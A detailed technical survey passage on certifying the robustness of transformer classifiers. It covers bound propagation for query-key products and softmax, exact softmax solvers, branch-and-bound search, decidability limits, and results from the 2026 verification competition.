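DeepT recovers some precision after the softmax. The true attention weights of a token always add up to one, but points in the zonotope that encloses them need not. Suppose a token attends to two others with weights

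w₁ = 0.5 + 0.2e₁ + 0.05e₂ and w₂ = 0.5 − 0.2e₁ + 0.05e₃.

If both values are exactly 10, their weighted average must be 10, yet these weights allow anything from 9 to 11. Requiring w₁ + w₂ = 1 forces e₃ = −e₂, which makes the average exactly 10. With more tokens, this constraint rarely removes all the error, but it still eliminates a noise term or narrows the range of several. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) also uses shared noise terms to capture how one softmax weight falls as another rises. It states that softmax had no sound set-level treatment, but DeepT had already provided one.

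Bonaert and colleagues report that DeepT's average certified radii are 28 times those of the previous state of the art. They also certified sentences in which every word may change to any of its synonyms at once, where checking each combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. However, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* that DeepT is much faster than the backward method of Shi and colleagues but does not certify more. The two papers probably compare DeepT with different versions of the older verifier, the first with the mixed scheme and the second with pure backward substitution. If so, zonotopes mainly made good bounds practical to compute on deeper models.

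### Letting the proof choose the plane

Huang and colleagues questioned the criterion used to choose the planes. Minimising the volume under a plane minimises its average error over the box, but a robustness proof depends on the one input where the margin is lowest, and a plane that is poor on average may be very accurate there. Because that input isn't known beforehand, they made the planes adjustable and used an optimizer to improve the final margin.

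They get the adjustable planes from Shi and colleagues' finding that two valid upper planes have the same average error. Any weighted average of the two is also a valid upper plane with that average error. In the running example, weighting 2q + k − 2 and −q + 3k + 3 in the ratio 11 to 1 cancels the dependence on t and gives a bound of 2.5, compared with 3 and 8 for the planes by themselves.

They also tried curved bounds. A quadratic surface can follow the saddle more closely than a plane, with an average error of 1 instead of 1.5 in the example, and any plane tangent to a suitably curved surface is a valid bound. The advantage largely disappears when the verifier goes back to a plane, because the tangent plane at the centre of the box also has an average error of 1.5. On one-layer classifiers for SST, a set of film reviews, the tangent version certified an average Euclidean radius of 0.431,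 worse than the 0.466 for the fixed planes.

Blending did modestly better. On three-layer Yelp models, it raised the average radius from 0.130 to 0.142 and gave the largest radius of the three methods on 58 of 60 instances. On one-layer SST models, it raised the radius only from 0.466 to 0.468. Checking one radius on a three-layer model took up to 100 seconds with blending, compared with 21 for the fixed planes.

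Liu and colleagues arrived at the same blends in May 2026 by a different route. Their tool, BuFFeT, starts from the observation that the lower of two upper planes is always the tighter one. Writing U for the plane that is exact at the lowest q, and U′ for the one that is exact at the highest, the best available bound is

min(U, U′) = U − ReLU(U − U′).

This expression is not linear, and carrying both planes through every layer would multiply the number of cases exponentially. But it contains the one nonlinear function that verifiers have spent a decade learning to bound. Replacing the ReLU with a line αx below it, where α is between 0 and 1, gives

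(1 − α)U + αU′.

Setting α to 0 gives the plane of Shi and colleagues, and setting it to 1 gives the alternative. Lower bounds work the same way. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so an optimizer can search that whole range, and a poor choice only makes the bound looser.

BuFFeT comes in two versions. The rule-based version, r-BuFFeT, sets α to 0 or 1 by the rule given earlier for the lower line of a ReLU, which compares how far the range of U − U′ extends below and above zero. The published formulas make this range symmetric about zero for every product. In the example, U − U′ equals 3q − 2k − 5, which runs from −6 to 6 over the box. The rule as written therefore always ends in a tie, and r-BuFFeT's gains presumably come from how the code computes the ranges or breaks ties.

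The optimized version, o-BuFFeT, gives every product its own α and adjusts these values with Adam, an optimizer normally used to train networks. Each step computes a new lower bound on the margin, and the search stops as soon as the bound is positive. The search took around 800 steps on one Yelp problem that could not be proved with the fixed planes.

Liu and colleagues tested ten text classifiers. Eight were standard transformers with one, two, three or six layers, trained on SST or Yelp, and two were TinyBERT, a compact pretrained model with four layers. Each model had 140 tasks, for 1,400 in all. Each task was to find the largest certified radius around one word, measured in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. The baseline was the mixed scheme of Shi and colleagues. With one layer, all three methods performed about equally. With six, the rule-based r-BuFFeT certified radii up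 to 1.8 times as large as the baseline's, and the optimized o-BuFFeT up to 3.6 times. On TinyBERT the ratio reached about 2.7. r-BuFFeT certified smaller radii than the baseline in a few cases, and o-BuFFeT did so in one.

The average time to find a radius shows what the optimization costs:

| Model | Fixed planes | r-BuFFeT | o-BuFFeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 1 layer | 0.06 s | 0.09 s | 5.8 s |
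| SST, 3 layers | 1.05 s | 1.76 s | 102 s |
| SST, 6 layers | 11.4 s | 12.6 s | 974 s |
| Yelp, 6 layers | 8.1 s | 9.4 s | 673 s |
| TinyBERT on SST | 4.3 s | 5.3 s | 281 s |

Across all ten models, o-BuFFeT took between 34 and 97 times as long as the baseline. The ratio does not rise with depth, because each optimization step takes about as long as one run with the fixed planes.

The factors of 1.8 and 3.6 are best cases, and a smaller experiment suggests how much a typical proof may gain. At a fixed radius on the three-layer SST model, 100 steps of o-BuFFeT improved the lower bound on the margin by an average of 0.46%. A tighter softmax bound improved it by 1.18%, and the two together by 1.61%. A change in margin is not directly comparable with a change in radius, but these figures give little evidence that the product planes were the main source of looseness in that model.

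### Why depth makes it worse

The largest error of a product plane is the width of the q range times the width of the k range. If loose bounds in one layer double both widths in the next, the largest error there quadruples. By comparison, doubling the input range of a ReLU only doubles the height of the triangle that encloses it. Each attention score in the smallest vision transformer also sums 64 products, each with its own error, before dividing by 8. These errors widen the ranges that enter the softmax and the weighted average, and the result feeds into the next layer's queries and keys.

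Halving the widths of both the query and key intervals cuts the error to a quarter, which is why the verifier can certify robustness again if the perturbation radius is small enough.

The radii that Shi and colleagues certified with their planes show the effect. The table gives the Euclidean radius for the most sensitive word, averaged over ten sentences, and in brackets the distance to the nearest real word that changed the answer:

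| Layers | Yelp | SST |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.384 (0.695) | 0.418 (0.560) |
| 2 | 0.116 (0.773) | 0.305 (0.520) |
| 3 | 0.042 (0.826) | 0.169 (0.497) |

On Yelp, the certified radius falls from 55% of the distance to the nearest harmful word to 15% and then 5%. The true robust radius lies between the certified radius and that distance, since a harmful point in the space of word vectors need not be a real word. Part of the decline could therefore be a real loss of robustness. But on the same models, the second layer shrank the radius certified with plain intervals by a factor of about a thousand, and the radius certified with planes by a factor of three, so the bounding method clearly has a large effect.

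One-layer results on text also make a verifier look better than it would on deeper models. When one word changes, only its own query and key are uncertain in the first layer. Each head then has only one attention score that multiplies an uncertain query by an uncertain key, and the other scores are exactly linear in the input or don't change at all. Huang and colleagues observe that every position is uncertain from the second layer on. This probably explains why better product planes made little difference to one-layer models in both 2026 papers, and why the advantage of blending grew with depth when Huang and colleagues measured the widths of the ranges inside a three-layer network. When an image is perturbed within a pixel ball, by contrast, every patch is uncertain from the first layer, so nearly all of the 38,809 scores that each head computes for a 224-pixel image are products of two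 uncertain vectors.

None of these experiments used images, and a standard vision transformer has at least 12 layers. The radius shrinks by a factor of about three per layer on Yelp and about 1.6 on SST. A crude extrapolation to 12 layers would leave radii of 0.000002 on Yelp and 0.003 on SST. At the Yelp rate, BuFFeT's largest gain on any task would offset the shrinkage from little more than one layer.

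## Bounding the softmax

Once the verifier has bounded the products of queries and keys, it has an interval for every attention score. It next has to deal with the attention weights that softmax computes from these scores, and for a proof it needs to know only how far the weights can lower the margin. Working backwards from the margin, it calculates how much one unit of weight on token j adds to it. Call this coefficient cⱼ. It is negative if attention to that token favours a wrong class. For a row of n tokens whose scores lie in the intervals [lⱼ, uⱼ], the verifier has to find

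min Σ cⱼ softmax(s)ⱼ, over all scores with lⱼ ≤ sⱼ ≤ uⱼ.

For a standard vision transformer and a 224-pixel image, the verifier must solve this problem 197 times per head and layer, with 197 scores each time. An underestimate is still sound, but it lowers the bound on the margin and may make the proof fail. Some designers avoid the problem by replacing softmax with another function.

### Relaxing the softmax first

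The simplest method bounds each weight separately and applies the coefficients afterwards. A weight is smallest when its own score is at its lowest and all the others are at their highest. Take three tokens for which eˢ can be anything from 1 to 2. The smallest possible weight is 1/(1 + 2 + 2) = 0.2 and the largest is 2/(2 + 1 + 1) = 0.5. If c = (−1, 1, 2), the lowest total uses 0.5 for the first weight and 0.2 for the other two:

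−0.5 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.1.

These weights add up to 0.9, which no softmax can produce. Adding DeepT's constraint that they sum to one raises the bound to 0.2, still below the true minimum of 0.25. The new bound uses weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which are also impossible. No eˢ here is more than twice another, so the same is true of the weights, but 0.5 is 2.5 times 0.2.

The sum constraint can matter much more over several layers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured its effect on a two-layer toy transformer with four tokens, using zonotopes that also keep products of noise terms. At ε = 0.05, the constraint reduced the average width of the output bounds from 197 to 32. A similar constraint on layer normalisation, used alone, reduced it to 7.7.

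Bound propagation also needs to know how each weight varies with the scores, so it encloses the weight between two linear functions. The weight of token 1 can be written as

w₁ = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(sⱼ − s₁)), with the sum over all j ≠ 1.

The older verifiers, starting with that of Shi and colleagues, relax the softmax one step at a time. They bound each exponential above and below by a line, add up these bounds, and then bound the reciprocal of the sum in the same way. Liu and colleagues' BuFFeT still bounds the exponential and the reciprocal separately.

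Each step adds its own error. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, kept the curves for as long as possible. One pair of their bounds uses the same two steps but replaces a curve with a line only where its shape requires it. The other pair starts from a different formula:

w₁ = exp(s₁ − log Σ exp(sⱼ)), with the sum over all j.

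The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex, so the expression in the outer brackets is concave, as an upper bound should be. Only the outer exponential then has to be bounded above by a line. The lower bound can keep the outer exponential and approximate the sum instead.

With two tokens, the weight depends only on the difference between the scores. Suppose this difference can be anything from −2 to 2. At the midpoint the true weight is 0.5, and the formulas of Wei and colleagues give these bounds there:

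| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Interval for the weight | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Lines at every step | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| Curves, exponential then reciprocal | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Curves, log-sum-exp | 0.32 | 0.67 |

The upper line is worse at this point than a constant that ignores the scores. Wei and colleagues found the same weakness in random tests with more tokens, where the upper linear bound was sometimes at least ten times as loose as the constant. They proved that the log-sum-exp upper bound is never looser than the one derived through the reciprocal. They could prove the same for the lower bound only with two tokens, although it usually holds with more.

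Bound propagation cannot use the curves directly, so Wei and colleagues replace each with its tangent plane at the centre of the score intervals. They therefore linearise once, at the end, instead of at every step.

The tangents were tested on three attention-based handwritten-digit classifiers trained to resist attacks, using the first 500 test images and pixel changes of up to 6/256. On the medium network, which was 98.2% accurate, the certified share rose from 11.0% with the older linear bounds to 46.0% with the best log-sum-exp variant. On the largest network, it rose from 1.6% to 11.6%. The gain was much smaller on film reviews, where the share rose from 26.4% to 28.2% at the largest perturbation tested, so softmax was probably not the main source of looseness in that model.

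### Solving the row exactly

None of these bounds use c, but the verifier has c by the time it needs the answer, and it needs only a single number. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) showed that the verifier can compute the exact minimum efficiently.

Write yⱼ = exp(sⱼ). Each yⱼ lies between Lⱼ = exp(lⱼ) and Uⱼ = exp(uⱼ), and the quantity to minimise becomes

R(y) = Σ cⱼyⱼ / Σ yⱼ.

This is the average of the coefficients, where token j counts with mass yⱼ. Now hold every mass fixed except yᵢ. Let A be the sum of cⱼyⱼ over the other tokens, and D the sum of their masses. Then

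R = (cᵢyᵢ + A) / (yᵢ + D), and its derivative in yᵢ is (cᵢD − A) / (yᵢ + D)².

The numerator of the derivative does not contain yᵢ, so R increases, decreases, or stays constant over the whole interval and reaches its minimum at an endpoint. Starting from any minimum over the box, one can move the masses to endpoints one at a time without increasing R. The minimum over the box therefore occurs at a corner, where every score is at one end of its interval.

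A box with n scores has 2ⁿ corners, too many to check for 197 tokens, but most of them can't be the minimum. Adding mass to a token moves the average toward that token's coefficient. At the minimum, every token with a coefficient below the average therefore has its largest mass, and every token with a coefficient above it has its smallest.

To prove this, let ρ be the minimum value of R. For any masses in the box,

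R(y) − ρ = Σ (cⱼ − ρ)yⱼ / Σ yⱼ.

The left side is never negative and is zero at the minimum. The denominator is always positive, so the same masses also minimise the numerator. The numerator is a sum with one term per token, so we can choose each mass independently, taking the largest value if cⱼ < ρ and the smallest if cⱼ > ρ. If cⱼ = ρ, any value works.

The verifier does not know ρ in advance. But if it sorts the tokens by coefficient, those with the largest mass come first and those with the smallest mass follow, so it only has to find where to cut the list. There are n + 1 places to cut, which makes 198 candidates for a row of 197 tokens. In the example with c = (−1, 1, 2) and masses between 1 and 2, there are four:

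| Tokens at their largest mass | Masses | R |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | 2/3 = 0.667 |
| First | 2, 1, 1 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| First two | 2, 2, 1 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| All | 2, 2, 2 | 4/6 = 0.667 |

The exact minimum is 0.25, compared with 0.1 from separate intervals for the weights. This fits the rule, since only the coefficient −1 is below 0.25. Once the list is sorted, running totals make each candidate quick to evaluate, so the time grows only slightly faster than the number of tokens. For 16 tokens, Rezazadeh and Davoodi's solver took 0.0004 seconds, about 300 times faster than trying all 65,536 corners, and the answers agreed to within rounding error. Running the solver on −c and negating the result gives the exact maximum.

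The mathematics is older than its use in verification. Rezazadeh and Davoodi note that the corner property is a classical fact about such ratios but present the reduction to n + 1 candidates as new. Researchers in fuzzy logic have used the same reduction since 2001, in the Karnik-Mendel algorithm. *A multi-objective reliability-redundancy allocation problem with active redundancy* (2020) describes this algorithm as sorting the values in a weighted average and switching from upper to lower weights at one point in the list.

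### Results on small image models

Rezazadeh and Davoodi built the solver into CROWN, a widely used bound-propagation method, and called the result Vertex-CROWN. CROWN supplies the score intervals. The coefficients are also uncertain because they depend on the value vectors, so the verifier replaces each coefficient with its lower bound. This is sound because softmax weights are never negative. The solver then bounds each row, and the verifier adds these bounds to the remaining terms of the margin.

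The first image tests used classifiers with one attention layer followed by a linear layer, and allowed every pixel to change by up to ε on a scale from 0 to 1. In the binary task, the network distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, reading each image as 16 patches of 7 by 7 pixels. Rezazadeh and Davoodi trained it from three random starts and ran the verifiers on up to 1,000 correctly classified images each time. For the task with all ten digits, they divided the images the same way and used up to 500 per run.

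| Task | ε | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros and ones | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| Zeros and ones | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Zeros and ones | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| Ten digits | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Ten digits | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The gain is largest at medium perturbations. The score intervals are narrow when ε is small, so CROWN's own relaxation is already adequate, and other errors cause both methods to fail when ε is large. The ten-digit task is harder partly because a proof needs nine positive margins instead of one.

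These percentages are shares of correctly classified images, so they are higher than certified accuracy. The ten-digit network was 87.5% accurate, so its certified accuracy at ε = 0.02 is about 11%. All the certified rates come from ordinary floating-point arithmetic, but the proof of exactness assumes exact real numbers.

A fuller test added a residual connection and a feed-forward block after the attention, but no layer normalisation. The verifier must then also relax the feed-forward block, which loosens the coefficients it passes back to the softmax. Rezazadeh and Davoodi therefore computed the margin against each wrong class by both methods and kept the better bound.

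The evaluation on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, used the first 100 test images for each of five training runs and counted misclassified images as failures. Clean accuracy was 70.8%, and certified accuracy at ε = 0.02 rose from 5.6% to 14.0%, or from 28 to 70 of the 500 images. Vertex-CROWN certified all 70 without using CROWN's bounds. For a narrower network with two heads instead of four, certified accuracy rose from 9.6% to 25.2%. On greyscale versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs, the network classified only 34.6% of images correctly, and certified accuracy at ε = 0.01 rose from 0.4% to 2.6%.

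The exact solver takes almost none of the running time. On full blocks trained on handwritten digits, the combined method took 1.13 seconds per image, compared with 0.11 for CROWN. Rezazadeh and Davoodi estimate that sorting and checking the candidates took 0.0002 seconds of that 1.13. Bounding the scores, values and feed-forward block took nearly all the rest.

A verifier that adjusts its relaxations to the property can sometimes beat an exact softmax step. α-CROWN optimises the slopes of its linear bounds to raise the final margin, much as BuFFeT optimises its planes. On a trained block with several heads and a residual connection, α-CROWN certified 41.0% at ε = 0.03, while Vertex-CROWN certified 33.7%. At ε = 0.05, α-CROWN certified only 6.7%, while Vertex-CROWN certified 16.3%. Vertex-CROWN took 0.07 seconds per trial on this block, about a fiftieth of α-CROWN's time. The two approaches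 correct different errors, and a verifier could in principle take the better of their two bounds, as the combined method already does with plain CROWN.

The effect of longer sequences is harder to judge. Rezazadeh and Davoodi also ran 600 synthetic trials at each sequence length, with ε = 0.02 and simple interval products for the scores. The exact solver certified 18.0% of trials with four tokens, 5.3% with eight, 0.7% with 16, and none with 32, 64 or 128. The log-sum-exp bounds of Wei and colleagues certified 12.8% with four tokens and fell to zero at 16.

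A full-size vision transformer has more tokens than any of these. Part of the fall occurred because there was much less robustness to prove with more tokens, not because the bounds were loose. The reported averages imply that the margin left by the best attack shrank from about 0.25 with four tokens to 0.01 with 128, while the gap between that margin and the certified bound grew only from 0.46 to 0.54. Trained networks need not follow this pattern. A zeros-and-ones classifier with 49 tokens reached 92.5% at ε = 0.03, more than the 16-token version.

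### The limit of score intervals

Rezazadeh and Davoodi conclude that no sound method given only the coefficients and score intervals can return a tighter lower bound than theirs. Suppose a method returns a lower bound of 0.26 for the running example. The masses 2, 1 and 1 are within the intervals and give 0.25, so the bound is false for scores that the method cannot rule out. The same argument applies to every row.

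A tighter certificate therefore needs information that the intervals leave out, such as how the scores vary together. If a change in brightness raised or lowered all three scores in the example by the same amount, every weight would stay at one third and the sum would stay at 0.667. But the intervals for the individual scores would not change, so the exact solver would still return 0.25.

Scores in one row are related in a way that a verifier can use, because they all share the same query:

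q·k₁ − q·k₂ = q·(k₁ − k₂).

If two keys are similar, the difference between their scores stays small even when the query varies widely. Softmax depends only on such differences, so bounding them directly gives tighter bounds on the attention weights than subtracting one score interval from another. Zhang and colleagues represent each score as a polynomial in the noise terms, so the terms two scores share cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

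They tested the idea on a simpler property, namely whether the same token always receives the most attention. In the first layer of a small transformer with 16-dimensional tokens, their method certified this more often than CROWN at all six perturbation sizes, by 28 percentage points on average. Its certified rate also matched the share of cases in which a strong attack failed, so no sound method could have certified more. The first layer is a favourable setting because its scores are exact quadratic functions of the input, whereas deeper layers receive inputs that already contain approximation error.

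The intervals also omit how a token's score varies with its value. Suppose that in the running example the first token's mass is 1 + t and its coefficient is −1 + t, for some t between 0 and 1. Its coefficient is then most harmful only when the token receives the least attention. The true minimum is 0.633, at t = 0.32, but a verifier that bounds masses and coefficients separately combines a mass of 2 with a coefficient of −1 and gets 0.25 again.

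Rezazadeh and Davoodi measured these losses on attention problems small enough to check on a dense grid of inputs. With a single row, the exact solver improved on the log-sum-exp bound by 0.048 but left a gap of 0.205 to the true minimum. Bounding the values separately caused 0.157 of that gap, and treating the scores as independent caused the other 0.048. With two rows, the remaining gap was 0.379, and 0.151 of it arose because the verifier added the worst cases for each row, even though no single input produces both. In a third problem, relaxing a ReLU layer after the attention loosened the bound by 0.625.

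A verifier can also recover some of these relations without tracking them explicitly, by splitting the perturbation set and proving the property for every piece.

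## Exact answers by search, and how far they reach

When a bound fails to prove the property, a complete verifier splits the case into smaller ones and continues until it has either proved the property for all of them or found a counterexample.

Splitting the perturbation set works well when it has only a few dimensions, but a pixel ball around a 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072. Verifiers therefore usually split the ranges of values computed inside the network instead.

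In the toy network with two pixels, backward substitution proved a margin of at least 0.233. Suppose a user needs at least 0.25. The bound does not settle the question, so the verifier treats the two signs of h₂, the only ReLU input that straddles zero, separately:

| Case | a₂ | Margin | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₂ ≤ 0 | 0 | x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 0.5 |
| h₂ ≥ 0 | x₁ − 2x₂ | −x₁ + 4.5x₂ | 0.3 |

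Both values exceed 0.25, which completes the proof. If the user needed 0.35, the case h₂ ≥ 0 would fail. The formula is exact in that case, so its lowest point, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2, is a real counterexample.

For larger networks this becomes branch and bound. The verifier keeps a list of undecided cases, which at first contains only the original problem. It takes a case from the list, splits one ReLU at zero and computes a bound for each half. It discards a half if its bound is positive and otherwise adds it to the list. The property holds if the list becomes empty. The search rarely has to split every ReLU, because a case can often be proved after a few splits and then needs no further splitting.

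The bound for each case also needs to use that case's condition. In the case h ≤ 0, α,β-CROWN computes a lower bound on M + βh instead of on the margin M, for some β ≥ 0. Inside the case, βh is never positive, so the result is also a lower bound on M. Outside the case, a positive β makes M + βh larger than M, so images that don't belong to the case lower the minimum less. The verifier adjusts β to make the bound as high as possible.

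### Splitting functions that stay curved

The functions inside attention stay curved however finely the verifier splits their ranges. For q in [1, 3] and k in [−1, 2], the planes that enclose the product q·k have a maximum error of 6. Halving the range of q gives two boxes and reduces the maximum error to 3, and halving the range of k as well gives four boxes and reduces it to 1.5. Further splits keep shrinking the error but never bring it to zero. A search over products and exponentials may therefore go on forever if the smallest margin is exactly zero, whereas a search over a ReLU network must eventually end.

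*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended the search to such functions with a method called GenBaB, which is now part of α,β-CROWN. GenBaB splits the range of a number that feeds into one or more nonlinear functions. For example, an entry of a query vector multiplies the matching entry of every key, so a single split tightens the bounds on all of those products. GenBaB treats softmax as exponentials followed by a division, and can split the inputs to either.

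Zero is the only sensible place to cut the input range of a ReLU, but for other functions the midpoint is often a poor choice. Take eˣ for x between 0 and 4, enclosed between the straight line through its endpoints and the tangent at its midpoint. The area between these lines is 81.6. Cutting at 2 reduces the total area to 24.8, and cutting at 2.6 reduces it to 18.9, because the function curves most at the upper end. GenBaB searches for the cut that leaves the smallest area, or the smallest volume for a product. It does this in advance for a grid of possible ranges and stores the results in a table that it reuses for every image. Building the table for a vision transformer took 746 seconds.

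GenBaB must also choose which of thousands of numbers to split. Computing a full new bound for each candidate would take too long, so it estimates the bound instead. When backward substitution reaches a candidate z, the bound on the margin has the form Az + c. Splitting z changes the relaxation of the functions that z feeds, and so changes A and c. GenBaB already has linear bounds on z in terms of the pixels, computed in its first run. It substitutes these without going back through the layers in between to estimate the new bound for each half. An older rule designed for ReLU networks stops before this substitution and ignores the term Az.

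Shi and colleagues measured the effect of both choices on 100 hard instances for a small GELU network without attention. Optimized bounds without splitting proved 44 instances. A basic search with the older rule and cuts in the middle proved 64. The better estimate raised this to 74, and the better cutting points raised it to 82.

GenBaB saves time by recomputing only the range of the number it splits. A split in the first layer of a transformer therefore does not tighten the stored ranges of the queries and keys in the second layer.

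### What the search gained on vision transformers

Shi and colleagues tested four vision transformers with one or two layers and three or six heads. They used adversarial training on CIFAR-10, because models trained without it can be verified only at a much smaller ε. Each pixel value could change by up to 1/255. They removed images on which an attack succeeded and images that plain CROWN could certify, then kept at most 100 of the rest for each model. Each proof had a 300-second limit.

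| Model | Instances | Proved without splitting | Splitting ReLUs only | Splitting all functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 92 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 72 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

Search raised the number of instances proved from 22 to 242 out of 300. DeepT, the zonotope verifier, proved two. Splitting only the ReLUs in the feed-forward blocks proved 235, so also splitting the functions inside attention added only seven.

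A likely reason is that a ReLU split removes an error completely, while splitting one factor of a product only halves it, and each attention score is a sum of many products. Results on LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network that also multiplies uncertain quantities but contains no ReLUs, are consistent with this. On two LSTMs trained on CIFAR-10, search raised the number of proofs only from 16 to 20 and from 9 to 14, out of 100 each.

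The large gain on vision transformers therefore depends on using ReLU in the feed-forward blocks, as Shi and colleagues did. The original vision transformer uses GELU, which no split makes exactly linear. The GELU results above suggest that search would still help, but those networks had no attention.

### An exact encoding with sparsemax

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, instead changed the transformer so that a general-purpose optimizer could represent it exactly. The main obstacle was softmax, since linear and quadratic constraints cannot express an exponential exactly. They replaced it with sparsemax, which subtracts a threshold τ from every score and sets negative results to zero:

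pᵢ = max(uᵢ − τ, 0), with τ chosen so that the weights add up to one.

For scores of 1.2, 0.9 and −0.5, sparsemax's threshold τ is 0.55 and the weights are 0.65, 0.35 and 0. The weights are linear in the scores as long as the same tokens keep a positive weight, so sparsemax is piecewise linear, like a ReLU.

The encoding uses yes-or-no variables to sort the scores and record which tokens receive a positive weight. Quadratic constraints express the products of queries and keys. Liao and colleagues also removed the division from layer normalisation. The result is a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program, which they gave to Gurobi, a commercial solver, to find the smallest change that alters the model's answer. If the solver finishes, it returns the exact distance to the nearest counterexample, which is more informative than a yes or no at one fixed ε.

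The application was a lane departure warning. The model received ten snapshots of a car's movement over one second, each with 14 numbers, and predicted whether the car would leave its lane within the next second. The transformer had one layer, two heads and about 1,600 neurons, and only the last snapshot could change. Even so, the encoding needed about 2,500 yes-or-no variables and 700 quadratic constraints.

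Five test cases took an average of 2,367 seconds each, and some reached the one-hour limit. Liao and colleagues reduced the average to 223 seconds by computing tighter ranges for the attention weights and searching for counterexamples close to the original input before moving outwards.

A ReLU network of similar size, with ordinary layers in place of attention, was slightly less accurate than the transformer, at 97.5% compared with 98.3%. Of 60 inputs, the transformer was more robust on 26, less robust on 32 and equally robust on two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A larger comparison covered five trained networks of each kind, each tested on 20 inputs. The ReLU networks were robust to changes with a total size of up to 0.01 in all 100 tests, but the transformers were robust to them in only 69 of 100.

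Loose bounds cannot explain this gap, because the method uses none in its final answer. The gap is a counterexample to the idea that transformers are always more robust, which some attack-based tests on images had suggested. It is weak evidence about large vision transformers, since the networks and inputs were tiny and all the data came from one driving task.

### Limits in principle

Faster solvers can extend these limits, but some difficulty will remain. Huang and colleagues note that exact methods cannot yet handle transformers the size of BERT. Exact verification is NP-hard even for ReLU networks, but NP-hardness describes the worst case, so a search may still finish quickly on many images.

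*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024), by Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, examines the broader question of whether any input makes a given transformer encoder produce a certain output. An encoder reads a whole sequence at once, as a vision transformer does. For encoders with exact arithmetic and inputs of any length, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it correctly for every encoder. If the encoder stores numbers with a fixed number of digits, the problem becomes decidable in the cases they study, but some of these cases are NEXPTIME-hard, which makes them provably harder than any problem in NP.

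Adding a decoder, which produces an output sequence step by step, makes almost all such questions undecidable. Any lower bound on their difficulty for encoders also applies to encoder-decoder models, because encoders are a special case of them.

Robustness is still decidable for a deployed vision transformer, because the model reads a fixed number of patches and a computer can represent only finitely many different images of that size. A program could in principle run the model on all of them, but this would take too long.

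### The 2026 competition

The annual verification competition shows what current tools can do within a practical time limit. Anyone can propose a benchmark, including competing teams. The proposer sets the time limit for each instance, and the rules cap the total for one benchmark at six hours. The organizers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. Teams may tune their tools to the networks. In the previous year, they had to choose their settings before the final test sets became public (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

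For each benchmark, the tool with the most points scores 100, and the others score in proportion to their points. This gives every benchmark equal weight, but the score does not show how hard a benchmark was. On the road-sign benchmark, for example, α,β-CROWN scored 100 without proving any instances, because it found the most counterexamples.

The α,β-CROWN team proposed the vision transformer benchmark, which has two networks trained on CIFAR-10. One has two layers and splits each image into four patches, and the other has three layers and uses 16 patches. Both have three attention heads per layer and use batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation. They have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, so even the smallest standard vision transformer is more than 1,100 times as large. The difference in attention is even greater, as the three-layer network computes about 2,300 attention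 scores between patches for each image, compared with 5.6 million in the standard model.

There are 100 images for each network, every pixel value may change by up to 1/255, and each proof has a limit of 100 seconds. Ladner and colleagues report the following results, shown here next to those for a benchmark of convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes:

| Tool | Vision transformers: proved | CIFAR-100: proved | CIFAR-100: refuted |
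|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 123 of 200 | 127 of 200 | 33 |
| Vibecheck | 111 | 125 | 33 |
| PyRAT | 70 | 88 | 31 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 | 104 | 33 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 0 | 33 |

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, but this result needs separate checking. None of the tools found a counterexample for a transformer, and α,β-CROWN left 77 instances undecided.

SuperSimple, which does no splitting, proved nothing on either benchmark, partly because the proposers had removed everything that plain bound propagation could prove. The benchmarks therefore tested search almost entirely. Vibecheck, the runner-up in the overall ranking, was a new entry from a team at Stony Brook University, which wrote the program in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

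α,β-CROWN had also won in 2025, when Kaulen and colleagues ranked NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. Vibecheck had not yet entered, and PyRAT ran on a machine without a graphics processor, whereas in 2026 it used one. Part of any change in PyRAT's results between the two years could therefore come from the hardware.

The CIFAR-100 networks are residual networks, which are convolutional networks with connections that skip layers. They have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, at least 33 times as many as the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled 160 of their 200 instances. This suggests that attention is harder to verify than convolution, but comparing this 80% with the transformers' 61.5% exaggerates the difference, because the CIFAR-100 benchmark deliberately kept some images with known counterexamples, about 18% of the total. α,β-CROWN refuted 33 instances and proved 76% of the rest.

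The training also differed. Training for the CIFAR-100 networks used CROWN's bounds, which tends to produce networks that CROWN-based tools can verify. The transformers trained mainly on attacked images, and only the three-layer one also had a small training penalty based on interval bounds.

### Why these rates are not certified accuracies

Certified accuracy covers a whole test set, but the transformer benchmark leaves out two groups of images. Including the images whose classification an attack can change would lower the rate, and including those that are easy to certify would raise it. The result depends heavily on how many images are in each group.

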